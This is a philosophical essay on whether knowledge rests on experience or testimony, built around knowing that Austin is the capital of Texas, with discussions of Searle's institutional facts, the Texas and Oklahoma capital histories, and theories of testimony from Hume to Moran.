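# Whether the human concept of truth rests on direct experience or on testimony: the case of a US state capital

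## The question and the terms it needs

Someone asks a woman who has never been to Texas what its capital is, and she immediately answers "Austin". She is right, and she is sure of it. When asked how she knows, she supposes that she learned it at school, but she cannot name the teacher or the book, and she may have learned it from a quiz programme or a jigsaw map of the United States. She has never checked it. Most people who can name the capital of Texas are in roughly her position, and few have ever thought this a problem.

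Her answer falls within epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and people's reasons for their beliefs, and more narrowly within the epistemology of testimony, which deals with what people learn from being told. David Hume and Thomas Reid discussed testimony briefly in the eighteenth century. According to a post on Cambridge University Press's blog, epistemologists then wrote little about it until the 1990s.

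This neglect is odd, because so much of what we know depends on what others tell us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* counts history, science and politics among the things people know largely in this way, and an earlier version of the entry points out that many people have never seen a baby born. Even plain observations depend on other people. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony*, an essay on when reports deserve belief, holds that a lawn's owner can see that it is green today but would not know that grass in general is green unless others confirmed it. A ten-year-old can know that the Greeks of 1000 BC made bronze weapons. He relies on strangers who found a piece of metal in the ground, identified it as bronze, recognised it as part of a weapon and dated it.

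### Four questions in one

The question of whether the woman's belief about Austin rests on experience or on testimony has no single answer, because it combines four questions. What makes it true that Austin is the capital? What justifies her in believing it? What gives the words "Austin" and "capital" their meaning when she uses them? And where did she get the concept of truth, which she applies when she insists that the answer is true and not merely what everybody says?

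The law of Texas and the practice of the people who live under it make Austin the capital. Philosophers call such facts institutional. Austin would still be the capital if no school outside the state ever mentioned it, and neither her experience nor anything her teacher told her makes it the capital.

What justifies her belief is a separate question, and the obvious candidate is testimony: her teacher's word, an atlas, perhaps years of news stories about the Texas legislature with an Austin dateline. Philosophers have long disputed whether testimony can justify a belief by itself or only with independent evidence that the source is reliable. On either view, her reasons don't include a visit to Texas.

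Direct experience can still contribute to what she means by her words. Suppose she grew up in Sacramento, the capital of California, and once toured the building where the state legislature meets. Her understanding of "capital" then comes partly from having seen one. But she has no such experience behind her use of the name "Austin". She uses it for the city that other people call Austin, and has little else to connect the name to that city.

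She acquired the concept of truth before she learned any fact about Texas. On one account, people acquire it when what happens differs from what they expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, argues in *The Useful Idea of Truth* that he needs the two words "belief" and "reality" because his beliefs determine what he predicts, while only reality determines the result. A man who firmly believes he can fly expects to be safe when he steps off a cliff, but he falls anyway. If this account is right, a child who reaches into a biscuit tin expecting a biscuit and finds it empty has begun to acquire the concept. She will one day apply it to Texas, though experience has never contradicted her expectations there. On a rival account, the concept would come more from conversation, in which children hear people contradict and correct each other.

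The answer to one of the four questions can change while the answers to the others stay the same. If Texas moved its seat of government to Houston, the woman's belief would become false, but her reasons for it and the meaning of her words would not change. If she discovered that her only source was a brother who used to invent capitals, Austin would still be the capital, but she would have lost her reason for believing it. A three-year-old may repeat "Austin is the capital of Texas" after a parent. The sentence is true and the source is good, but the child has hardly any idea what a capital is. A somewhat older child may understand the sentence well enough but not yet realize that a confident adult could be wrong about it.

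Keeping the questions apart also helps avoid a mistaken inference. Many people think of truth as a relation between a sentence and the world, but this definition does not imply that knowing a truth requires direct experience of the part of the world it concerns. That conclusion needs a further premise about how people come to know things, and anyone who accepts the premise has to explain what it implies about the woman's knowledge of Texas.

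### Belief, knowledge and justification

To believe something is to take it to be true, and the usual signs are a readiness to say it sincerely and act on it. The woman believes that Austin is the capital, so if she had to write to the governor of Texas, she would send the letter there. A pupil who has memorised the capitals as a chant, and can reach "Austin" only by starting from "Tennessee, Nashville", is a borderline case, because whether he has a belief about a city depends on what else he could do with the words.

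The question concerns knowledge that something is the case. The university textbook chapter *What is knowledge* distinguishes this from knowledge of how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, which takes practice. On the traditional analysis, a person knows a claim if she believes it, it is true, and she is justified in believing it. A clerk who has worked in the Texas legislature for twenty years clearly knows that Austin is the capital. The hard cases, called the Gettier problem after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, are those in which a belief meets all three conditions by luck. Suppose a printer's error shifts the column of capitals in a school atlas by one line, so that nearly every state has the wrong city beside it, but a second error puts Austin back beside Texas. A pupil who looks up only Texas forms a true belief and has a good reason for it, since atlases are usually right. Many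 philosophers would still not call this knowledge.

Justification is whatever makes it reasonable or legitimate to hold a belief. It does not guarantee truth, since a pupil who looked up Oklahoma in the same atlas would have an equally good reason for a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a clear case and a doubtful one. In the first, a fan hears that his team won last night from a friend he knows to be a highly reliable sports reporter, and he is plainly justified in believing it. In the second, he hears the same news from a stranger. He has no reason to doubt the stranger but also no track record by which to judge the stranger's honesty, and opinions differ on whether he is justified.

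### Testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" more broadly than everyday English, where the word suggests a courtroom. The Austin case calls for a broad sense, in which testimony is any spoken or written report that others may rely on for its content. A teacher telling a class that Austin is the capital of Texas is a clear example. Textbooks, maps and encyclopedias also count, even when no single person vouches for the whole work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a United Nations population report by a commission whose members had researched different regions. Before the report came out, no member believed the combined claim about North, Central and South America, yet the commission seems to have testified to it.

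C. A. J. Coady's 1992 book defines testimony more narrowly, with three conditions. First, the statement must be evidence for what it states, and the speaker must offer it as evidence. Second, the speaker must have the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly. Third, the statement must bear on a disputed or unresolved question and be directed to people who need evidence on the matter. Critics objected to each condition. Against the first, they described a speaker whom everyone knows to be wildly unreliable about spontaneous human combustion and who announces that it happens all the time. He seems to testify, although his word is not evidence. Jennifer Lackey's later account defines testimony separately for speakers and hearers. A speaker testifies when she performs an act of communication and reasonably intends its content to convey information. A hearer can also receive testimony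 when he reasonably takes an act of communication to convey information, whatever the speaker intended.

*Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* goes further and defines testimony from the receiver's side. A statement is testimony for someone who takes it as information about something else she wants to know about. In one of the essay's examples, Robert takes notes at a conference to refresh his own memory. The notes are not normally testimony to him, but someone who did not attend can use them as testimony about what happened. A woman in her seventies who finds her childhood diary can read it as a report of events or as an expression of a young girl's mood, and she treats it as testimony only in the first case. Reading a text as testimony also means granting its author some authority, as a participant, an eyewitness or an expert. When the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper vouched for the supposed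 Hitler diaries in 1983, people briefly took them as Hitler's testimony, until the diaries were exposed as forgeries.

A road sign fits some of these definitions better than others. A sign at the city limit that reads "Austin, capital of Texas" has no verb and no speaker beside it, so it is a poor fit for the simple definition in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, on which testimony is the assertion of a declarative sentence to a hearer or an audience. Coady's third condition is also an awkward fit, since few drivers arrive with the question unresolved. The sign easily counts as testimony on Lackey's account, because the officials who put it up meant its wording to inform passing drivers. It also counts in the broad sense, which has to include signs because much of what people know about places comes from signs, labels and maps.

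### Direct experience

Direct experience means perceiving a thing itself rather than a report of it. A visitor who watches members vote from the public gallery of the Texas House of Representatives has direct experience of a legislature at work. A pupil who hears a teacher describe the vote also has an experience, but the pupil perceives the teacher's report.

Even clear cases of direct experience tend to involve some testimony. The visitor sees people press buttons or raise their hands, but relies on others to know that they are elected members and that their votes are binding. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* makes the point with a bottle labelled "Vinegar". Its owner can smell and taste the contents, but that only compares them with the contents of other bottles with the same label. To trace the bottle back to the factory, he would need shipping papers and production records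 written by other people.

A photograph of the Capitol in Austin is harder to classify. Light from the building formed the image, and nobody had to assert anything for the picture to show a dome. But a viewer who does not already recognise the building cannot tell from the dome which city it stands in. The viewer learns that from the caption, which is testimony. A live broadcast of a governor's inauguration comes closer to being there, since the viewer sees the event as it happens. Someone else still chose the shots, and the viewer takes the broadcaster's word that the pictures are live and come from Austin. It seems best to divide such cases, counting what the image shows of the scene towards experience and what captions and commentators add as testimony.

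Physical traces, like pictures, can reduce a person's dependence on testimony. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person believes that Joan is in Arkansas because Mary says so, and then receives a card from Joan with an Arkansas postmark. The card makes the person much less dependent on Mary, but it is not the same as seeing Joan in Arkansas.

### Why language models sharpen the question

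A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable settings, which its developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions. Many current models also take in images and use search engines and other tools. The online mathematics magazine *Plus* explains that a model names Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea because it has learned that "Malabo" is extremely likely to follow the words "the capital of Equatorial Guinea is". Such a system can produce "Austin" as promptly as the woman does, but if it has trained on text alone, it has only other people's words to go on. Critics think this difference is decisive. The columnist Cringely argues that truth lies in the relation between a sentence and the world, such as between "it is raining" and the actual sky, and that a model has only ever had the sentences. *Large Language Epistemology*,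 an essay in a personal newsletter, attributes human reliability to the constant testing of beliefs against reality from infancy, whereas models learn from existing representations of the world, now including images. Defenders answer that most people also have only other people's words for state capitals. Owain Evans made a similar point about mathematics in *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, noting that many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem but few have been through the proof. He suggested, while calling parts of his account speculative, that a model answering without step-by-step reasoning draws on many human answers at once and gives more weight to sources that tend to be accurate. Neither the woman nor the model has been to Austin, so the disagreement is over whether the rest of her life, with its empty biscuit tins and wrong turnings,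 gives her belief about Texas something that a model's training does not.

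## What makes Austin the capital of Texas

Suppose the woman flies to Austin to see for herself and sits in the public gallery of the Capitol. She needs other people to tell her that the people voting below are the state's legislators. Even once she knows this, she has not seen that Austin is the capital. If Houston were the capital and a hurricane had forced the legislature to meet in Austin for a month, she could see the same thing from a gallery there. Looking harder would not help, because being a capital is a status that people have given the city.

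### Statuses and declarations

The philosopher John Searle asked how people create things like money, government, property and marriage. His basic formula was "X counts as Y in C", where X is the thing that receives a status, Y is the status, and C is the context in which X has it. For example, a piece of printed paper (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C), though a chemist could not discover this by analysing the paper. Tieffenbach notes that the X and Y terms refer to the same thing under different descriptions. Austin and the capital are therefore the same object, so the woman walking through the city should not expect to find a second one.

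*Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* explains Searle's view that a thing has a status only if people in the society widely accept a rule that assigns it. The status brings rights and duties, such as a Swedish citizen's right to vote in Swedish elections. Searle holds that every such status creates some kind of power, and that this power works by giving people reasons to act.

Searle argues that people create these statuses through declarations, which are speech acts that make their own content true. When the chair declares a meeting closed, saying so closes it, whereas the truth of a remark that it is raining depends on the weather. The speaker needs the authority to make the declaration and often has to follow a procedure, so a passer-by who said the same thing would not close the meeting. Searle claims that all institutional facts are created and maintained by representations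 with the logical structure of a declaration, even when nobody makes a formal announcement.

### The Texas provision

The Texas constitution of 1876 formally declares Austin the capital in section 58, the last section of Article III. It requires the legislature to hold its sessions at the city of Austin, "which is hereby declared to be the ...". The University of Texas law school has transcribed the section in Tarlton Law Library's *Article III*. An online copy of the current text, Counsel Stack's *Article III, § 58*, has the same wording apart from capital letters.

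Searle's formula fits the provision closely. X is the existing city of Austin, Y is the status of seat of government, and C is the State of Texas under this constitution. A convention wrote the declaration in 1875 and the constitution took effect the next year, so the words had the authority that the passer-by at the meeting lacked. Texans only had to accept the general rule that what their constitution lays down is law, and did not each need an opinion about Austin.

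The status also creates powers and duties, as the theory predicts. Between legislative sessions, the governor must live at the seat of government unless the legislature provides otherwise, according to Counsel Stack's *Article IV, § 13*. In 1876 the state paid legislators up to five dollars for every twenty-five miles they traveled to and from the seat of government, so the choice of Austin affected how much a member from El Paso could claim.

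Austin had been the capital for decades, with an interruption, when the declaration of 1876 confirmed its status. *Art. III, § 57*, a State Law Library commentary that also covers section 58, dates the choice of Austin as permanent capital of the Republic of Texas to 1840. After a Mexican invasion in 1842, the government moved to Houston and then to Washington-on-the-Brazos, but the citizens of Austin refused to give up the archives. The capital returned in 1845, and voters confirmed it in 1850. They voted again in 1872, when Austin received 63,377 votes, Houston 35,143 and Waco 12,776, according to Texas Escapes' *Austin as Texas Capital*. By 1875 the matter was so settled that the delegates apparently adopted section 58 without debate, and nobody has gone to court over it since.

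Section 58 never uses the word "capital", so a reader has to make the small inference that the "seat of government" is the capital. The commentary treats the two terms as interchangeable, as most Americans do, and this causes no problem for Texas.

The constitution could make Austin the seat of government without using the word "declared". In 2025 a Texas legislator, Cain, proposed in *H.J.R. No. 86* to replace the second half of the sentence with "the seat of government is the City of Austin". In an atlas, those words would be a report that could be false, whereas in the constitution they would make Austin the seat of government because of who had adopted them and how. The proposal also provided that if the legislature created a special "District of Austin" out of Travis County, the district would become the seat instead. The legal seat could then have changed without any government office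 moving. Legislators defeated a bill to create the district in March 2025, as the Austin Monitor reported.

The woman can best check her belief, then, by reading the constitution. If her school atlas disagreed with it about the seat of government, the atlas would be wrong, because section 58 makes Austin the seat of government, while testimony could only report that it is. Reading the section is not direct experience of Austin's status either, since she perceives only the text. The best evidence for her belief is therefore neither direct experience nor testimony, although almost everyone who holds the belief got it from testimony.

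### Rivers, old names and the Earth's core

Few facts depend on an official declaration the way Austin's status as capital does. Austin also lies on a river, and anyone who walks south from the Capitol can see it for themselves, though they may need a map to learn that it is the Colorado and a sign to be sure that the city is Austin. If every map left the river out, the maps would all be wrong, and a legislature could not put a river there by declaring one.

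Austin was once called Waterloo. People give places their names, so this fact too began with what people said and wrote. But it is now in the past, and nobody can observe or change it. The best check is a document from the 1830s, such as a letter or a land record, and a historian has to ask who wrote it and whether the writer was in a position to know. If all such documents burned, it would still be true that the settlement was called Waterloo, though perhaps nobody could show it.

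The Earth's core is hot, though nobody has been there or ever will. It begins about 2,900 kilometres down, and the deepest borehole reaches only about twelve. Geophysicists infer its temperature from how earthquake waves travel through the planet and from laboratory experiments on iron under great pressure. Most people believe the core is hot only because geophysicists say so, just as they believe Austin is the capital only because their teachers said so. But reports about the core have to lead back to somebody's measurements and reasoning, while reports about Austin can lead back to a sentence that the delegates wrote. The core would stay at several thousand degrees even if all geophysicists announced that it was cold.

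A claim's subject matter does not always show which kind it is. "Austin has a capitol building" sounds much like "Austin is the capital". But if the state moved its government to Waco, Austin would stop being the capital, while the old building would remain and people might well still call it the Capitol.

### Guthrie and Oklahoma City

Texas is an easy case because law, habit and public opinion all point to the same city, as they did not in Oklahoma in 1910. Congress had granted Oklahoma statehood on the condition that the capital stay in Guthrie until at least 1913, and the delegates who wrote the state constitution accepted this. Oklahomans nevertheless voted on a permanent site on 11 June 1910, casting 96,261 votes for Oklahoma City, 31,301 for Guthrie and 8,402 for Shawnee, according to Digital Prairie's *June 11, 1910*, a page based on the state archives. Governor Charles Haskell then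 moved the state seal to Oklahoma City, according to the Oklahoma Historical Society's *The Story of the Capitol*, while Guthrie's officials insisted that their city was still the capital.

They were right, because the printed ballot left out one of the three questions voters should have answered, which asked of the proposed law "Shall it be adopted?" About seven in ten voters chose Oklahoma City, but the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held in *Smith v. State ex rel. Hepburn* (15 November 1910) that a vote to locate the capital was not a vote to adopt the law. There was therefore no law, and the vote failed as a declaration.

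Haskell conceded the point in a proclamation sealed at Guthrie, but still called the legislature to meet in Oklahoma City. Oklahoma's *Journal of the Proceedings of the Senate* records that on the first day, 28 November, senators voted to send the sergeants-at-arms to Guthrie for the legislature's furniture and typewriters. An act moved the capital only on 29 December. Opponents sued, and a Guthrie newspaper, The Oklahoma State Capital (1911), printed their complaint that the special session had sat in Oklahoma City instead of Guthrie, the seat of government. The state's judges upheld the act. In *Coyle v. Smith* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, on the ground that each state has the power to locate its own seat of government and Congress cannot take that power from a new state.

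A visitor to Oklahoma City in the first weeks of December 1910 could have watched the whole legislature at work, although the city was not yet the legal capital. Searle's account explains why, provided that people have to accept the rules for assigning a status rather than each status itself. Most voters did not want Guthrie as their capital, but they accepted the rules by which measures become law and judges settle disputes about them, even when the outcome went against them. If each status needed its own popular approval, Guthrie would have lost the capital in June.

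The case also blurs the line between making a fact and reporting it. New-State Tribune's *Oklahoma City Is Declared Capital* (1911) announced the federal ruling, but the justices had found that the state's legislators were entitled to declare Oklahoma City the capital in December, which is not itself a declaration in Searle's sense. Yet a ruling the other way would have sent the capital back to Guthrie, so the judges did more than describe the law. People who had correctly learned that Guthrie was the capital now held a false belief and, like a language model trained before a capital moves, needed new information to correct it.

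### Amsterdam and The Hague

The Texas provision treats the capital and the seat of government as the same place. In the Netherlands they differ: Amsterdam is the capital, but the government sits in The Hague, about 56 kilometres away, according to EBSCO's *Amsterdam, Netherlands*. A visitor who judged by the location of parliament, ministries and courts would wrongly conclude that The Hague is the capital.

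The Dutch constitution is also less explicit about the capital than the Texan one. Article 32, in the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *The Constitution of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2008* (2008), requires the swearing-in of a new king to take place "in the capital city, Amsterdam". This mentions Amsterdam as the capital without declaring it to be so, and the constitution has no closer counterpart to section 58.

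Searle could reply that generations of people treating Amsterdam as the capital amounted to a declaration, even without a formal one. This is plausible but makes his thesis harder to test, since almost any lasting habit of speech could count as a declaration. His claim about power fits the case better, because Amsterdam's status has at least one practical consequence, which was visible when Willem-Alexander became king on 30 April 2013. In a letter in the record of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal, 2013), the prime minister cited Article 32 and noted that the joint session would meet in the capital, Amsterdam.

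### Two objections

Reading a constitution is an experience, as someone who thinks all knowledge rests on experience may point out. But listening to a teacher is also an experience, and it does not count as direct experience of what the teacher describes.

A person who reads section 58 is closer to the fact than one who reads an atlas, because the section makes Austin the capital, but she cannot see from the text that it is in force. Cain's resolution is also on an official Texas website, laid out as a constitutional amendment, and it changed nothing. To tell the two apart, she has to know which one Texans adopted and whether they have since repealed it, and for that she relies on lawyers, librarians and officials. She is also probably reading a copy. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith complains that Searle confuses records of a thing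 with the thing itself, as when he counts a blip on a computer disk as money. The same distinction applies to a transcription of section 58, which is a report of what the constitution contains, so its reader has to trust the transcriber.

Another objection is that Austin's status depends on how people behave, which an observer can watch. A constitution that everybody ignored would have no effect, and if the legislature, the governor and the courts all moved to Houston and stayed there, Austin would eventually cease to be the capital, whatever section 58 said. Texas history partly supports this objection, because in 1842 the seat of government moved with the officials even though the archives stayed behind. On Searle's own theory, too, a status lasts only if people continue to accept it.

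Conduct helps to keep Austin the capital, and watching it provides some evidence of the city's status but does not settle the matter. Legislators met in Oklahoma City both before and after the act of 29 December, and the scene looked the same although the city's legal status was different. The Dutch government operates in plain view in The Hague, which is not the capital. An observer would also need to understand language to recognize much of the relevant conduct, because officials cite the constitution, address letters and call sessions.

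### What is special about Austin

Austin is therefore an unusually favourable example for defenders of testimony. Words made it the capital, so words can serve as the best evidence that it is, and a visit adds very little. The wording is short and public, and has hardly changed since 1876. Anyone can compare many copies of it, and few people have a motive to lie about it. A teacher who passes it on is unlikely to introduce a mistake.

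None of these advantages is guaranteed elsewhere. A patient who hears that a drug is safe, or a hiker who hears that the ice will bear her weight, relies on a report of something that no declaration can make true. Somebody has to have tested the drug or the ice, and the report is only as reliable as the test and the honesty of the people who passed it on. Even among institutional facts Austin is a simple case, and Oklahoma's capital in December 1910 was a harder one. People's acceptance helps to make Austin the capital, but a claim doesn't become true just because enough people repeat it. If every quiz book in Europe gave Houston as the capital of Texas, Austin would still be the capital and the governor would still have to live there.

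## Whether being told is enough to know

Suppose the woman who answers "Austin" learned it at nine, when her teacher told the class that Austin is the capital of Texas. The teacher knew her subject and did not intend to mislead anyone. The girl understood what the teacher said and believed it without checking. Philosophers disagree about whether she then knew the capital of Texas, and those who think she did disagree about why.

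In the *Confessions*, written around the year 400, Augustine lists things he believed on the word of others without having seen them, including events in the history of nations, facts about cities he had never visited and the identity of his own parents. He thought that people who refused to believe such things could do nothing at all in this life.

John Locke drew a harsher conclusion in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Other people's opinions floating in our brains, he wrote, make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. Applied to the lesson, his argument runs:

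1. A person knows something only if she perceives or works out for herself that it is true.
2. The girl has only her teacher's word that Austin is the capital of Texas.
3. So she does not know it.

Locke treated testimony as a ground for probable belief, which is stronger when the witnesses are many, honest and skilled, so the girl may reasonably believe her teacher. He ranked testimony below knowledge because, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, the hearer does not check the report herself and depends on the reliability and sincerity of others. But his first premise is so demanding that hardly anyone would know their own date of birth. Even a trip to Texas would not help the girl, since nobody can see that a city is the capital. Most philosophers have rejected the premise rather than accept these consequences.

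### Hume's track record and Reid's natural trust

David Hume argued in 1748 that people have good grounds for believing reports, but only because they have observed that witnesses usually tell the truth. He was an early reductionist, someone who holds that testimony justifies belief only through other evidence, in his case perception, memory and inference from past cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out the inference in steps, which the girl could adapt like this:

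1. My teacher is telling me that Austin is the capital of Texas.
2. She, or people like her, have generally been right when they told people things of this kind.
3. So she is probably right this time.
4. So Austin is probably the capital of Texas.

She doesn't need to run through the steps in her head. The philosopher Robert Audi separates how a belief arises from what supports it. The girl may believe her teacher at once, and the justification for her belief may still depend on other beliefs she could cite. The second step is the difficult one. By the age of nine she has checked many things adults told her, such as that lunch is at twelve and that the library is past the gym, but she has never checked a state capital.

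Thomas Reid thought that Hume had childhood the wrong way round. He argued in 1764:

1. If trust in other people came from reasoning and experience, it would be weakest in small children and would grow as they grew.
2. In fact it is strongest in small children, and experience limits it.
3. So it does not come from reasoning and experience, but is part of human nature.

Reid described two natural tendencies that fit together. The principle of veracity is people's inclination to say what they believe, and even great liars tell the truth far more often than they lie. The principle of credulity is people's inclination to believe what others tell them. On this view, the girl trusts her teacher much as she trusts her eyes, without a record of past successes for either.

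Psychologists have since tested how readily children trust, but even if Reid was right about children, his three steps explain only where trust comes from. They don't show that it is justified, since people also have a natural tendency to see faces in clouds. To conclude that the girl's belief is justified, Reid also needs the premise that a natural tendency which mostly produces true beliefs justifies those beliefs by itself, unless there is reason for doubt. Philosophers who hold this view about testimony are called non-reductionists, and they usually hold it about perception too.

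Audi objects to comparing testimony with perception because nobody can test their senses without relying on them, whereas anyone can use their eyes to test a report. But people can also use testimony to check perception. Someone who sees a very strange light in the sky may ask the people nearby whether they can see it too. Being able to correct one source with another does not settle which of them needs support.

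### Circular or too thin

C. A. J. Coady, whose strict definition of testimony the road sign failed to fit, attacked the second step of Hume's reasoning. He presented Hume with a dilemma:

1. Hume's inference works only if someone has observed that reports generally match the facts.
2. If the observers are people in general, the girl knows what they observed only because they reported it, so she is using testimony to vouch for testimony.
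3. If the observer is the girl herself, she has checked too few reports on too few subjects to conclude anything about testimony in general.
4. So the inference is either circular or too thin to support her belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the circularity with a chain of friends. To confirm what Alice said, I rely on Bill, and to confirm that Bill is reliable, I rely on Carly. Eventually I have to go back to Alice or find someone else. Coady also found this mistake in Hume, citing several passages where the observations Hume relied on had come from other people.

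James Van Cleve defends Hume. He accepts that the observations must be one's own but denies that they are too few. Over his life he has confirmed that the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal exist, and thousands of times he has found beer in the fridge or a restroom down the hall after someone told him where to look. He argues that what matters is how many of his checks came out well, not how many of his beliefs he has checked. Pollsters reason this way from a sample to a population. But a pollster's sample has to resemble the population, and Jennifer Lackey, a critic of both Hume and Reid, points out that testimony is too varied for this. People who report events in Greece 2,500 years ago are in a very different position from people who report what is in the next room. The girl's successes with lunch and the library therefore give her little reason to trust what she is told about state capitals.

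Tomoji Shogenji has a better answer to the charge of thinness. People constantly test testimony without trying to, because whenever they act on expectations based partly on what others told them, the outcome counts for or against those reports. If the girl grows up, writes to the governor at Austin and gets a reply, that slightly confirms what her teacher said, along with much else that she took on trust. Each confirmation is small, but an adult has accumulated a great many, covering whatever she does. This helps the grown woman more than the girl, who has only just heard the sentence.

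Coady's own argument for trusting testimony drew on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on interpretation. He argued that an explorer among Martians could learn their language only by assuming that what they say in front of things is mostly about those things and mostly true, so testimony that was generally false would be unintelligible. Peter Graham replied by imagining a community of honest people who speak accurately about what is in front of them, but whose perception and memory are so poor that most of their beliefs about anything further away are false. A visitor could learn their language but would be wrong to trust them about distant cities. Austin is a distant city to a class that has never been there, so Coady's argument may not cover the case the girl needs it for.

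### Fricker and the charge of gullibility

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees with Coady that nobody can establish the reliability of testimony as a whole without relying on testimony. She denies that this leaves hearers with nothing but natural trust. The argument she sets out to block is this one:

1. People often gain knowledge by being told.
2. A hearer cannot generally confirm independently that a given speaker is trustworthy.
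3. So people can gain knowledge by being told only if hearers have a right to presume, without evidence, that any speaker is trustworthy unless something special counts against it.
4. So hearers have this right.

Fricker, whose position is called local reductionism, accepts the first premise and rejects the second. She holds that a hearer needs evidence only that this speaker is trustworthy about this matter on this occasion, not that people in general tell the truth. Being trustworthy here means roughly that if the speaker were to say it, it would be so. Such evidence is often available, and it concerns the subject as well as the speaker. A man who is notoriously inaccurate can still be relied on to know what he had for breakfast, and a careful friend may be unreliable about a quarrel in which she is emotionally involved.

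The teacher does well by this test. The girl could point out that her teacher gives the same lesson every year, was right about the rivers when the class looked at a map, and would gain nothing by lying about Texas. But the map is itself testimony, and so is most of what the girl knows about how schools choose teachers. How much this matters depends on how strict the reductionist demand is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the hearer's reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony at all, which would leave the girl with few. Fricker requires only that the evidence for trusting a speaker not rely on that speaker's own word. The girl meets this requirement because her evidence may draw on a general picture of the world that she built up partly from what others told her. By allowing this, Fricker gives up Hume's project of tracing everything we learn from others back to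 our own senses, as she readily admits.

Elizabeth Fricker calls the general right to presume that speakers are trustworthy "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Anyone who has mastered a language knows that speakers can lie or make mistakes, and Fricker thinks hearers should take this into account when deciding whether to believe someone. Lackey supports the charge with an example. A man sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and reads in it that tigers have eaten some of their friends. He has no reason to doubt the report, but he can't tell whether the aliens use the words as we do or whether they are joking. He therefore has no reason to believe it either, and it seems irrational for him to accept it.

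Some non-reductionists reply that the right to trust comes with a duty to watch for reasons to doubt the speaker. Fricker herself says that a right which lapses whenever something raises a question about the speaker is much more limited than a right to believe whatever one hears. On this view, the two sides ask hearers to behave in much the same way and disagree mainly about what justifies it.

Strangers are a harder case for the local reductionist. A traveller in a foreign city asks a passer-by the way to her hotel and seems to learn that it is three blocks down the road, although she knows almost nothing about him or about how honest people there are. The local reductionist can answer that the traveller knows something about the situation, for instance that people rarely lie about directions. But such general knowledge is weak support for trusting one particular stranger.

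Evidence also suggests that people are bad at the monitoring Fricker recommends. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) reviews psychological research on detecting deception and concludes that monitoring speakers produces beliefs no more reliable than blind trust does. It qualifies this conclusion because research outside the laboratory suggests that people discover lies by other methods. Other researchers dispute the pessimistic reading altogether. In any case, the finding is a bigger problem for the traveller, who has little to go on but the passer-by's manner, than for the girl. Her reasons for trusting her teacher concern the subject and the teacher's record, and do not depend on how honest the teacher looks.

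### Entitlement and assurance

Tyler Burge defends a version of the right that Fricker attacks. According to his Acceptance Principle, which Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, examines in detail, a person is entitled to accept a proposition that someone presents as true and that she understands, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks that reflection alone can establish this, without any survey of how often people are right. His 1993 argument, applied to the lesson, goes roughly as follows:

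1. The girl understands the teacher's sentence, and the teacher presents it as true.
2. Making an intelligible statement takes rational abilities, so such a statement presumably comes from a rational source.
3. Reason is a guide to truth.
4. So, without stronger reasons for doubt, the girl is entitled to accept that Austin is the capital of Texas.

Burge uses the word "justification" only when a person is aware of her entitlement, so the girl can have the entitlement without ever having thought about it. To explain why hearing the teacher's voice does not make the belief depend on perception, he compares it to reading a mathematical proof. The reader has to see the page to follow the proof, but the look of the page plays no part in making the theorem true or the proof convincing.

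Burge's argument moves too quickly from rationality to truth, since rational people lie when they have reason to and honest ones can be misinformed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his reasoning would apply equally in a world where speakers were usually unreliable, and hearers there would hardly be entitled to believe them. Graham also raises doubts about the argument, though he defends non-reductionism himself. Even if the argument succeeds, it entitles the girl to her belief without relying on anything about teachers or state capitals, and it would equally entitle her to believe a sentence on a scrap of paper.

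Richard Moran puts the teacher back at the centre. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement, and develops an idea of Angus Ross's about what speakers do when they tell people things:

1. In telling the class that Austin is the capital, the teacher openly takes responsibility for its truth.
2. By doing so she gives the class a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence.
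3. The girl recognises what the teacher is doing and believes her.
4. So the girl's belief rests at least partly on the teacher's assurance.

Defenders of the second premise argue that nobody can assure another person of something by accident, whereas a fingerprint in an ice-cream shop is evidence that someone was there even if he didn't mean to leave it. The premise also helps explain why the girl could fairly protest "But you told us!" to her teacher if Austin turned out not to be the capital.

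A boy waiting in the corridor is a problem for this view. Through the open door, he hears the teacher say that Austin is the capital of Texas. He knows the teacher as well as the girl does and judges what people say just as sensibly, but the teacher was not speaking to him and gave him no assurance. He still seems to learn the capital. Lackey concludes from cases like this that the assurance makes no difference to how good the belief is. Moran's supporters can reply that only the girl has a right to complain if the teacher is wrong, but that right does not make her better informed than the boy.

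Sanford Goldberg argues that the assurance also does not settle the older dispute. Even if the teacher takes responsibility for the claim, the girl may be responsible for choosing whom to rely on, as a client who knows little law must still choose a good lawyer. A reductionist and a non-reductionist could both accept Moran's account of telling and still disagree about how much evidence that choice requires.

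### Small children

The girl is nine and has caught a few adults out. A three-year-old has not, and non-reductionists have built an objection on her:

1. If reductionists are right, a three-year-old can learn from her father's word only if she has independent reasons to think him reliable.
2. She has no such reasons.
3. She nevertheless learns many things from him, such as that her grandmother is coming on Sunday.
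4. So reductionists are wrong.

In Alvin Plantinga's example, a father tells his five-year-old that Australia is a large country with a continent to itself, and the child simply believes it. The child could perhaps infer it from his father's record of being right, but he could not have used such reasoning for the first things he learned from other people.

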